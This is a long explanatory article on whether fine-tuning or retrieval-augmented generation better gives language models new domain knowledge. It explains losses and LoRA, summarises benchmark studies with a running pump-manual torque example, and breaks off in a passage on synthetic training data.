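# Fine-tuning versus retrieval for giving language models domain knowledge

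## What is the difference between training knowledge into a model and retrieving it for each question?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its knowledge comes from the text it was trained on and does not change once training ends. A model finished in spring has no record of a product released that summer, and it contains little or nothing from documents that never reached the public web, such as a company's internal procedures. Organisations that want a model to answer questions in their own field therefore have to supply the knowledge, and there are two main ways to do so. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen text so that the knowledge becomes part of the model. They can also use retrieval, in which a search program finds passages relevant to each question and adds them to the model's input.

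Suppose a manufacturer sells a pump with a maintenance manual that limits the torque (twisting force) on the casing bolts to 40 newton-metres. A year later, the manufacturer finds cracked casings and lowers the limit to 35. No language model has this manual in its training data. A technician asks one what the torque limit is for the casing bolts.

Fine-tuning and retrieval differ in how often they give the technician the current number. Further training can also damage abilities that the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Unlike a model that answers from training alone, a system that uses retrieval can show the technician the passage behind its answer, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the retrieval literature. A manufacturer that has to justify its system to a safety inspector will also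 want to know whether someone who repeats the work gets the same result.

### Tokens, weights and the next-token loss

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common method splits the rare word "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den", leaves the other words whole, and makes the full stop its own token. This keeps the vocabulary manageable and lets the model handle words that were not in its training data.

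The model consists of a fixed series of calculations and a large set of numbers, its weights. Small models have millions of weights and the largest have more than a trillion. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The model's context is all the text it is processing at that point, including the question and what it has written so far. The weights do not change while it answers.

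Developers set the weights by pretraining. They start from random numbers and run the model over an enormous body of text, typically between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ tokens according to *Large Language Models -- the Future of Fundamental Physics?* (2025). At every position the model assigns some probability to the token that really comes next, and the loss measures how badly it did. In the notation of *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), slightly simplified, the loss over a text of T tokens is

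L(θ) = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), with t running from 1 to T.

Here θ stands for all the weights together and xₜ for the token at position t. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1, that position adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. For each weight, the training program calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. The size of the step is called the learning rate. The text doesn't need to be labeled, because the right answer at each position is the token that appears there. Facts get into the weights as a by-product, because giving "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" lowers the loss.

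### The training route

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, called the base model. In its simplest form, continued pretraining (some papers call it unsupervised fine-tuning), engineers cut the chosen documents into pieces and run next-token training on them. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft compared fine-tuning with retrieval. For fine-tuning, they used pieces of 256 tokens and went through the collection at most five times. Engineers usually take much smaller steps than in pretraining, since large ones risk catastrophic forgetting. The Microsoft researchers searched over settings and chose learning rates between one millionth and fifty millionths.

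Supervised fine-tuning replaces the documents with pairs: a question or instruction x and the wanted answer y. The training program then maximises

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

summed over all the pairs and all the tokens of each answer. This is the next-token loss with its sign reversed, except that only the answer counts. Developers use this method to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

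The two kinds of fine-tuning have different effects. According to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, continued pretraining determines what a model knows, while instruction tuning, the most common kind of supervised fine-tuning, controls how it responds. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In its experiments, continued pretraining raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9.4% to 14.1%, while extra rounds of supervised fine-tuning hardly helped. The division is not strict, though. A training pair that asks for the torque limit and gives the answer "40 newton-metres" contains a fact as well as a way of answering. Ovadia and colleagues say only that instruction tuning does not *necessarily* teach a model anything new.

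In this approach, the engineer trains the model on the pump manual, which includes the sentence "Tighten the casing bolts to no more than 40 newton-metres." Before training, the model might give the token "40" a probability of 0.02 at that point, since many numbers would fit, and the token adds 3.9 to the loss. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is, say, 0.9 and the token adds only 0.1. The engineer then does some supervised fine-tuning so that the model answers questions instead of continuing the manual. When the technician asks about the bolts, the context contains only the question, so the model has to produce the 40 from its weights. Memorizing the manual's sentence is not enough, because the technician's wording appears nowhere in the manual.

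Then the limit drops from 40 to 35. The model doesn't change, so the engineer has to train again on the new edition. If the second run starts from the model trained on the old edition, it must raise the probability of 35 and lower the probability of 40, which the first run had raised.

### LoRA: fine-tuning with small added matrices

Training every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and each fine-tuned copy is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that has become one of the most popular. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) leaves each chosen matrix W₀ exactly as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

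W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The engineer chooses a small value for r, the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so it can change every entry, but only in patterns that a matrix of rank r allows. This reduces the number of trainable weights from d × k to r × (d + k). In GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix has about 151 million entries. With r = 4, LoRA trains 98,304 weights instead.

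At the start A holds random numbers and B holds only zeros, so BA is zero and training begins exactly at the base model. The method also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, which acts much like a learning rate. After training, the engineer can add BA to W₀, so that the model runs at its original speed, or keep A and B in a separate file and swap them in and out. For GPT-3, with r = 4 and only two of the four attention matrices in each layer adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

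LoRA rests on the hypothesis that the change a model needs to learn a new task has low rank, however large the model is. Hu and colleagues tested it on skills such as classifying sentences, summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, and LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. They did not test how many new facts the thin matrices can hold. LoRA is convenient for the pump manufacturer because, when the limit changes, the engineer can discard the old A and B and train a new pair on the new edition, starting from the untouched base model.

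### The retrieval route

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text-generating model with 400 million weights to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, and trained the model and the component that encoded the questions together on example questions with answers. Later work showed that a ready-made search component does well without additional training, and RAG now usually means that the model's weights stay frozen.

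Most of the work comes before anyone asks a question. First a program splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split the whole of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tried lengths from 80 to 140 tokens. Splitting at a fixed length is quick, but it can separate words that belong together. In the pump manual, it might leave "casing bolts" at the end of one passage and "40 newton-metres" at the start of the next.

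Next, an embedding model, a neural network separate from the one that writes the answers, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length (384 of them in the *Systems-Level Analysis* experiments). The idea predates current language models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe counting how often words appear near one another. For example, "cherry" might occur near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, and "strawberry" shows a similar pattern, so the two fruits get similar lists of numbers. Embedding models learn their numbers by training instead of counting, and they do so for whole passages. For question answering, developers commonly train them on pairs of questions and passages, so that a question scores higher with the passage that answers it than with passages that do not. The vectors and their passages go into a store called the index.

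The search component, called the retriever, embeds each question with the same model and compares the resulting vector with those in the index. It usually does this with the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. With vectors of only three numbers, the technician's question might be (0.8, 0.6, 0), and three passages of the manual might score as follows.

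| Passage | Vector | Dot product with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Torque limit for the casing bolts | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Lubricating the bearings | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |
| Address for returns | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The retriever takes the K highest-scoring passages. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 in training. Comparing each question with all 21 million passages would be slow, so they used an index that finds the nearest vectors approximately and skips most of the collection.

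In the last step, the program joins the K passages, puts them before the question, and gives the whole string to the model. A typical template, from *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), opens with "Based on the following context, answer the question", followed by the passages and the question. In the pump case, the context now contains the sentence with the torque limit, and the model gives "40" a high probability because the number appears a few lines above. When the limit changes, someone replaces the passage and embeds the new one. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* that only the passages affected by a change need to be replaced and embedded again. The next technician gets the new limit, 35, provided that the old passage has been removed from the index. Otherwise,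 both numbers may appear in the context.

A model that retrieves passages still relies on its weights to use language, to pick the right sentence out of those passages, and sometimes to supply the fact itself. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a general-knowledge question, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. A few systems combine training and retrieval. Tang and colleagues describe P-RAG, which trains a small set of weight changes for each document, retrieves the right set for a question and merges it into the model before answering.

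### Agents that search, and contexts that hold everything

In the procedure above, the search happens only once, so a bad search ruins the answer. Many newer systems use an agent, a model that runs in a loop and can call tools such as a search engine and act on the results. Tang and colleagues distinguish these systems by the model's control over whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop. An agent with the pump manual could look up the casing bolts, find a passage that refers to a table of limits in an appendix, and then search for the table.

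Agents do not always need embeddings. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex can explore files with text-matching commands like grep. The evidence on which kind of search works better is mixed. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) gave agents 116 questions about long conversation histories. Grep generally beat vector search, although the scores depended heavily on the software around the model. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues got the opposite result on questions about large bodies of program code. An agent with a vector index answered 65.2% correctly, compared with 46.2% for a design in which a planning agent sent a sub-agent to explore the files. Each correct answer from the index also cost less than half as much. But 41.8% of the sub-agent design's failures arose at the hand-off between the two agents, so the result is evidence against delegation at least as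 much as against grep.

A small collection may need no search at all. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) used fewer than a hundred passages, and one of its set-ups placed all the documents in the context of Claude 3 models, which accept up to 200,000 tokens. A 50-page pump manual, at perhaps 500 tokens a page, would take up an eighth of that. The model has to process the whole manual for every question, unless engineers save the intermediate results and reuse them, which takes a great deal of memory, as *CoinRAG* (2026) notes. Comparisons from 2024 and 2025, which *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) summarises, found that long contexts generally gave more accurate answers than retrieval but cost substantially more. Accuracy tends to fall, though, as unrelated text is added to the context. The collection also has to fit in the context, and the Wikipedia copy that Lewis and colleagues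 searched, at roughly two billion words, would not.

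## Which route answers questions about new facts more accurately?

A fair test of the two routes needs facts that were not in the model's original training data, since otherwise the model may answer correctly without either route. Ovadia and colleagues took such facts from Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training data of their three models ended. GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions about each passage and picked the two most specific. After checking the questions by hand, the researchers had 910, each with four options. They added each option to the question in turn and took the one the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

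The results shaped the early view that retrieval is the better way to supply knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions that each 7-billion-weight model answered correctly.

| Model | Base model | With retrieval | After continued pretraining | After continued pretraining with ten paraphrases per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 |
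| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 |

The base models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing because some questions give the answer away. One asks for a key issue behind the 2023 strike by the United Auto Workers union. The correct answer is stagnant wages, and the wrong options include cafeteria food and the colour scheme of the factories.

Continued pretraining raised Mistral's score by 2.3 percentage points but lowered Llama 2's. During training, the loss dropped sharply each time a model began another pass through the documents, which suggests that it was memorising their wording. To vary the wording, the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase each passage up to ten times. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases for all three models. The researchers hypothesise that a model learns a new fact only if the training data repeats it many times in different forms. Even with ten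 paraphrases, Mistral scored 28.7 points lower than it did with retrieval. Retrieval also worked less well on models that had already gone through continued pretraining without paraphrases, with Mistral's score falling from 87.5% to 81.0%.

The experiment's design suited retrieval because GPT-4 wrote every question from a single passage in the index, so the retriever always had one clear passage to find. The researchers also did not test supervised fine-tuning, and all their documents came from Wikipedia.

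In a separate test, Ovadia and colleagues used exam questions in anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, subjects already covered in the models' pretraining. Retrieval was again more accurate, but by a smaller margin. On prehistory, for example, Mistral scored 71.3% with neither method, 71.9% after continued pretraining and 75.0% with retrieval. Retrieval beat continued pretraining in 28 of the 30 combinations of subject, model and prompt, and both exceptions involved Llama 2.

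These retrieval scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from trying one to five passages. The best number of passages followed no pattern except in anatomy, where two usually worked well. With a poorly chosen number, retrieval could lower accuracy. On chemistry questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 scored 37.0% without retrieval, 28.0% with one passage and 38.0% with five.

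### When supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, added the missing method. They tested three models, again with 7 billion weights each, on more than 10,000 questions they built from Wikipedia's coverage of 2024 events, which were absent from the models' training data. The questions are "multi-hop", meaning each answer requires combining two or more facts. The retrieval system fetched 20 passages, a second model reordered them by relevance, and the best four went into the prompt.

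Mistral 7B scored 27.6% with no further training, 32.0% after continued pretraining and 65.4% with retrieval, which is consistent with the earlier results. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 81.3%. The order was the same for the two Llama models, and supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points on all three models.

This doesn't mean that the trained models had learned the events of 2024 better than a retriever could find them, because the training and test questions came from the same passages. Yang and colleagues cut the articles into passages of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. For each passage, DeepSeek-R1 wrote two questions for training and GPT-4 wrote two more for the test. A passage that short holds only a few facts, so a test question will often reword a training question.

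Yang and colleagues also gave the trained model a classification head, a small extra output layer that scores each option instead of writing text. They trained this layer on thousands of machine-written questions with four options each. The retrieval system had three worked examples in its prompt and had to give its choice as the next token, A, B, C or D. Part of the 81.3% may therefore come from skill at this kind of question. Results on QASC, an older set of school science questions with eight options, also suggest this. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's score on the physics questions from 35.4% to 80.6%, a gain almost as large as on the 2024 events, although much of that science was probably in the models' pretraining data. Skill at choosing among options would matter less for a technician who asks for a torque limit, because that question comes without options.

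The low score for continued pretraining is also doubtful. For this method, Yang and colleagues split the articles into 1,000-token chunks, each overlapping the last by 200 tokens, but their common training set-up shortened every sequence to 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, training covered less than two-fifths of the text.

### Practice questions and users' questions

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had already shown how much a trained model's score depends on the wording of the test. The study tested OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services. It trained each model on question-and-answer pairs, checked whether the model could repeat the answers, and then asked about the same facts in new ways. One set of 50 questions came from news articles of September 2024. Another had 150 facts about 25 invented people, such as their weight, age and job.

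All three OpenAI models reproduced every news answer that they had been trained on. When the researchers reworded the questions, the scores fell apart.

| Model | News, original question | News, reworded | Invented people, original question | Invented people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 98 | 100 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 66 | 99 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 56 | 91 | 19 |

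GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, had the smallest gap. The models did even worse on questions that required using the facts. On questions comparing two invented people, such as which of them was heavier, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34% to 39% after training, while the other two models got worse. The models also learned answers without the conditions under which they were true. One learned that the first-pitch temperature at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, and it gave the same figure when the researchers moved the date to 2030.

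Replacing a fact worked worse than adding one. Wu and colleagues renamed functions in a popular programming library and trained three models on the new names. The models could recite the new names but used them correctly only 6% to 18% of the time when asked to write a line of code. For changed medical guidelines, the same models correctly answered 30% to 54% of questions about a described patient. The pump manufacturer's change from 40 to 35 newton-metres also replaces an existing fact.

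*FineTuneBench* did not test retrieval, and Wu and colleagues changed only the number of passes through the data from the fine-tuning services' default settings. Even after training, Google's Gemini 1.5 models could repeat no more than 6% of the news answers, which reflects the limits of that service in 2024 more than those of fine-tuning. These failures also lower the study's best-known figure, an average of 37% on new questions about new facts.

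*Six Failed Runs*, an account from the University of Toronto, describes the same problem outside the laboratory. The dentistry faculty wanted an assistant to answer questions about its policies, and first fine-tuned a model on 94 policy documents. The model sounded professional but made up email addresses and names of forms. Cleaning the data and fixing a fault in the software that compresses the model did not help. The fourth run used 164 carefully chosen question-answer pairs, and the model was trained on each fact about 15 times. It did well on practice questions but failed with users. The sixth and last run used 2,198 pairs and scored ten out of ten on practice questions. Users then found answers that cited nonexistent documents, attached the wrong content to real document numbers, or denied knowledge of material in the training data.

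The fifth run instead trained the model to read documents supplied with the question. It got six out of six when a search step fetched those documents, but without that step it did worse than a model with no fine-tuning. The faculty then switched to retrieval.

The account is a useful warning about practice tests, especially ones with six or ten questions, but it is much weaker evidence of how much retrieval helped. The faculty gives no measurement of its own, and the claimed jump in accuracy "from 50.4% to 87.5% overnight" is just the two Mistral scores from Ovadia and colleagues. The faculty also treats the 37% from *FineTuneBench* as an upper limit for any method and any size of model, although GPT-4o mini correctly answered 98% of the reworded news questions.

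### Questions that the documents do not answer

In some studies, fine-tuning beat retrieval even though no overlap between training and test questions would explain the result. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared Gemma 3, a general Google model with 4 billion weights, with MedGemma, a version Google trained further on medical material. Each model answered 1,273 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, with and without retrieval, while the prompt, retrieval software and other settings stayed the same.

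| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training raised the score by 6.8 points, far more than chance would produce. Retrieval made no statistically significant difference to either model. For Gemma 3, it corrected 156 answers and made 145 correct ones wrong. Buskila asked every question three times in each set-up, 15,276 calls in all, and the answers agreed at least 99% of the time, so luck in the wording of individual answers doesn't explain the results. But there was only one MedGemma, so the test can't show whether a second medical training run would have produced an equally good model.

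Google trained MedGemma on a large body of medical data, while Buskila's index held the explanations that accompany the answers in another set of medical exam questions. These explanations are written like a textbook but may not have contained what a given question needed. Exam questions of this type also describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, and the answer often can't be looked up because it takes reasoning from several findings. The facts weren't new either, since Gemma 3's pretraining data presumably included a good deal of medicine. The study therefore shows that a well-made medical model beats a general one with a modest index, but it doesn't show which route answers questions about new facts more accurately.

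Even a correct passage may not be enough in a specialised field. In *ChipLingo* (2026), a chip-design project, the open model Qwen3-8B answered 24.5% of questions correctly without a passage and 31.8% when the prompt included the correct one. Continued pretraining on chip-design material raised the score to 48.2% without a passage. One likely reason is that a model needs background knowledge to use a technical passage, and a single passage rarely provides it.

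Two smaller comparisons went the same way:

- In *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026), which covers Japanese-style technical standards for river works, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights scored 2.92, against 2.29 for a general model with 20 billion. Retrieval from a graph of linked facts raised the general model's score by only 0.33.
- In a pilot on people's personal notes, reported in *CRMA* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 1.1 billion weights did better on questions that required inference than the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash with retrieval. For one collection of notes it won all ten comparisons, which is a very small number.

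Model size also matters, because a small model may fail to use a passage that contains the answer. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models with 360 million to 8 billion weights passages that were certain to contain the answer. In most of the 2,588 failures that Pandey analysed, the model ignored the passage and wrote something irrelevant. Pandey concluded that retrieval does more harm than good under standard tests for models below 7 billion weights. This fits Buskila's result at 4 billion, but fits less well with the large gains that Ovadia and Yang measured at 7 billion, though their models only had to choose among options rather than write an answer.

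The pump manual is the opposite case from the licensing exam. The torque limit appears in only one sentence, can't be worked out by reasoning, and was not in the model's training data. Here the studies from 2023 to early 2026 favour retrieval, provided the model is large enough to use the passage correctly.

### Comparisons on larger models

According to the literature review in *How To Train Your World Model* (October 2026), neither method is strictly better, but researchers widely agree that retrieval supplies knowledge more effectively, especially when the facts are obscure or specific to a field. Two other studies from the second half of 2026 tested this on models with up to 14 billion weights. Both trained the models on questions and answers, either alongside plain documents or instead of them.

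*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on five collections of documents: fictional patient records, research papers, stories and articles, company earnings reports, and IBM support notes. The model averaged 24.9 out of 100 without the documents, so it did not already know most of the answers. With the correct document in its context, it averaged 73.6.

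To test fine-tuning, the team had language models write questions and answers about each document and trained a separate pair of LoRA matrices on each set. With the matrices for the correct document loaded, the model averaged 64.5. Fine-tuning all the weights did worse, at 59.8. LoRA almost equalled having the document in the context on the IBM notes (74.3 against 74.7), but it did much worse on the earnings reports (49.0 against 66.8), where answers depend on exact figures from tables.

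Loading the right matrices requires already knowing which document holds the answer. In a more realistic test, a retriever chose the documents and the software averaged their LoRA matrices. On the IBM notes, the score fell from 57.4 with one retrieved document to 23.5 with three, barely above the 21.1 the model scored with no document. On the earnings reports, it fell from 34.5 to 4.9. A single LoRA trained on all the documents together, which the pump manufacturer would probably use, did better than averaging three but still scored only 40.0 on the IBM notes and 13.0 on the earnings reports.

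Ordinary retrieval stayed accurate when more passages were added. The only other method that did about as well was Cartridges, which does not change the model's weights. It stores each document as a compact, trained version of the intermediate results that the model computes while reading. Cartridges scored 29 points higher than the methods that change weights. A larger model did not help fine-tuning in this study. On Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, and with the correct document known in advance, LoRA averaged 50.8, compared with 68.9 when the document was in the context. That gap was about twice the one on Qwen3-8B. The study did not include any larger models.

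Trained-in knowledge came closer to beating retrieval in *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected about 170,000 news documents (341 million tokens) from June and July 2025, all later than the training data of the Qwen3 models they used. GPT-5 wrote 10,000 test questions from documents that had not supplied training questions, which avoids the overlap in the study by Yang and colleagues. The models had to write out their answers, and another model graded them. These are the percentages for the English questions.

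| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| LoRA | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Retrieval, one passage | 33.8 | 31.8 |
| Retrieval, best three of ten passages | 39.5 | 38.3 |
| RING | 35.1 | 41.2 |

The LoRA and full fine-tuning rows combine continued pretraining on the documents with training on question-answer pairs. Both methods scored lower than retrieval at both model sizes. Full fine-tuning trailed the best retrieval system by 12.6 points on the smaller model and 9.5 on the larger one.

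RING is a more elaborate form of training. Xu and colleagues copied the part of each model layer that earlier research had linked to stored facts, and trained only the copy on the news. A small router decides, token by token, whether to use the copy or the original. The model then learned to write out the relevant passage from memory before answering. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded attempts in which both the recalled passage and the answer were right. This last stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 28.4% to 35.1%.

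On the 14-billion-parameter model, RING beat the best retrieval system by 2.9 points in English and started answering in 0.78 seconds, compared with 4.85 for retrieval. In Chinese it was 1.9 points behind. The result shows that a model can store a large collection of new facts and recall them when asked, which earlier experiments had given little reason to expect. The comparison calls for some caution, because Xu and colleagues tested their own method against competing systems they had set up themselves. Retrieval did slightly worse with the larger model than with the smaller one, which is odd and may mean that a better retrieval system was possible. Every method also failed on more than half of the questions.

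For the strongest commercial models, the available tests compare retrieval with unaided answers, not with fine-tuning. They do show that large, recent models still need documents. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 115 questions about laws that had changed after their training ended. Without help, Claude scored between 0.08 and 0.11 on the quality of its legal reasoning and its use of the right version of the law, and ChatGPT scored between 0.18 and 0.21. With retrieval from a curated collection of laws, scores on all measures were between 0.78 and 0.88. With web search, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.67.

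*MatClaw* (2026) reports a similar comparison for code libraries used in materials science. Retrieval raised the scores of each of five models by 8.7 to 13.4 points. The newest models scored about 90% without retrieval, below the 96% to 97% that older models scored with it. The benefit was largest for the least-known libraries. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 90% on a popular library and 76% on an obscure one without retrieval, but 97% to 99% on every library with it. Retrieval would probably help even more with a private pump manual, which is more obscure than any of these libraries.

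None of these comparisons tested both fine-tuning and retrieval on a model of that class using the same documents. The largest model fine-tuned in the studies that tested both methods had 14 billion weights, and it was also the one for which fine-tuning was more accurate than retrieval in English.

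## Can more training data make fine-tuning match retrieval?

Most of the fine-tuned models in the comparisons above met each new fact in only a few wordings. Ovadia and colleagues stopped at ten paraphrases per passage, when accuracy was still rising. Later researchers trained on hundreds of times as much text as the original documents contain, nearly all of it written by language models. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Synthetic Mixed Training* to make models with 8 billion weights slightly more accurate than a good retrieval system on most of their tests. Models that memorized their documents but still could not answer questions about them show most clearly why extra text helps.

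### Memorised but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and had a program write a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work, always in that order. They trained small models from scratch on only these biographies, so they knew exactly what each model had read. The models learned to predict the start of each fact in the biographies more than 99% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and asked them the same questions about the other half.

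Accuracy averaged 9.7%, even though the models could recite every biography and had seen thousands of examples of how to answer such questions. Larger models and more than a thousand passes through the biographies did not help. Accuracy was noticeably higher, at 33%, only for the birth date, which came straight after the name.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from the model's internal numbers at a chosen point in the text. Just after the person's name, a probe did no better than guessing at identifying the employer. It succeeded only at the word right before the employer. The model had tied the employer to everything earlier in the biography (born on this date, in this town, studied this subject) rather than to the name alone, so a question that gives only the name leaves out most of what the model needs to answer.

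Training the models on five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. Changing only the wording gave 41%, and changing only the sentence order gave 70%. After training with both changes, probes could recover all six facts almost perfectly from the name alone. Even with only one biography per person, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about half of the people when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about the other half into the training from the start.

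These models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million weights in the main experiments, and had been trained on nothing else. A pretrained model has an advantage because its training data included many facts in many forms. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. But a pump manual resembles the single biography, because it gives the torque limit in only one sentence.

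### Facts learned in one direction

Even when the training data words a fact in many ways, a fine-tuned model can fail to recall it in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, including 30 like "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne." Each of the 30 appeared in 30 wordings, all with the description before the name. GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

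Facts trained in the opposite order failed in the same way. The model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, another model family, a much larger dataset, and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped. A likely reason is that the next-token loss changes the weights to make the name more probable after the description, but doesn't train the model to produce the description after the name.

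The effect may also show up in ordinary knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. When the sentence stating a fact is in its context, however, GPT-4 reverses the fact easily. So if a technician asks which bolts have a limit of 40 newton-metres, a model with the relevant passage in its context would answer, but a model that was only trained on the passage might not.

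Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. On the celebrity data of Berglund and colleagues, the model got nearly every reversal right with the facts in context and almost none after fine-tuning. The gap was smaller but still clear on statements about nonsense objects ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and on simple logical deductions.

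A larger test used 110 categories of animals and objects, with all the real words replaced by invented ones. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, probably because other sentences about the same animal supported the answer indirectly. Putting the facts in context still worked moderately better. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training text.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a model the facts in context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the one with the facts in context, and better on several tests. Much of its earlier weakness had come from consequences that the original training text didn't state.

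The experiment covers only one model, and nonsense words may have made the facts harder to read in context. For the largest datasets, the researchers kept only one in eight documents in the context, because longer contexts confused the model. Using nonsense words and leaving out documents probably made the results understate how well a model can use a document in its context.

There is also a mechanical fix specifically for reversals. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and similar phrases kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tests than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Most later work took a more general approach and had a language model write the missing text.

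### Writing new text from old documents

Rephrasing is the simplest way to produce synthetic data, which is training text that a language model writes from the source documents. It soon stops helping because a passage can be reworded in only so many ways. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) introduces EntiGraph, a method meant to produce text that goes beyond rewording, as lecture notes and online discussions go beyond a textbook. A language model first lists the entities in a document (people, places, objects and concepts). It then writes a new text about how two or three of them are related in that document, which is kept in its context to discourage it from making things up.

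The number of possible texts grows quickly with the number of entities in a document. One with 100 entities has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. For the pump manual, one text might relate the casing bolts to the torque limit and another the torque limit to cracked casings, and each would state the limit in a new context.

Yang, Band and colleagues started with 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens) from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn these into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, about 350 times as much. They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it the documents. Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points each time the amount of synthetic text doubled (log-linear scaling). With all 455 million tokens, training improved accuracy by about 80% as much as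 retrieval did. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same experiment, adds that the retriever almost always found the right passage, so retrieval was a strong baseline.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose its own ways to study each document, such as making a timeline for a history article or writing quiz questions. In this method, called Active Reading, the model then applies each one to the document, and the results become training text. The table gives the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. Each kind of rewritten text contained about four billion words.

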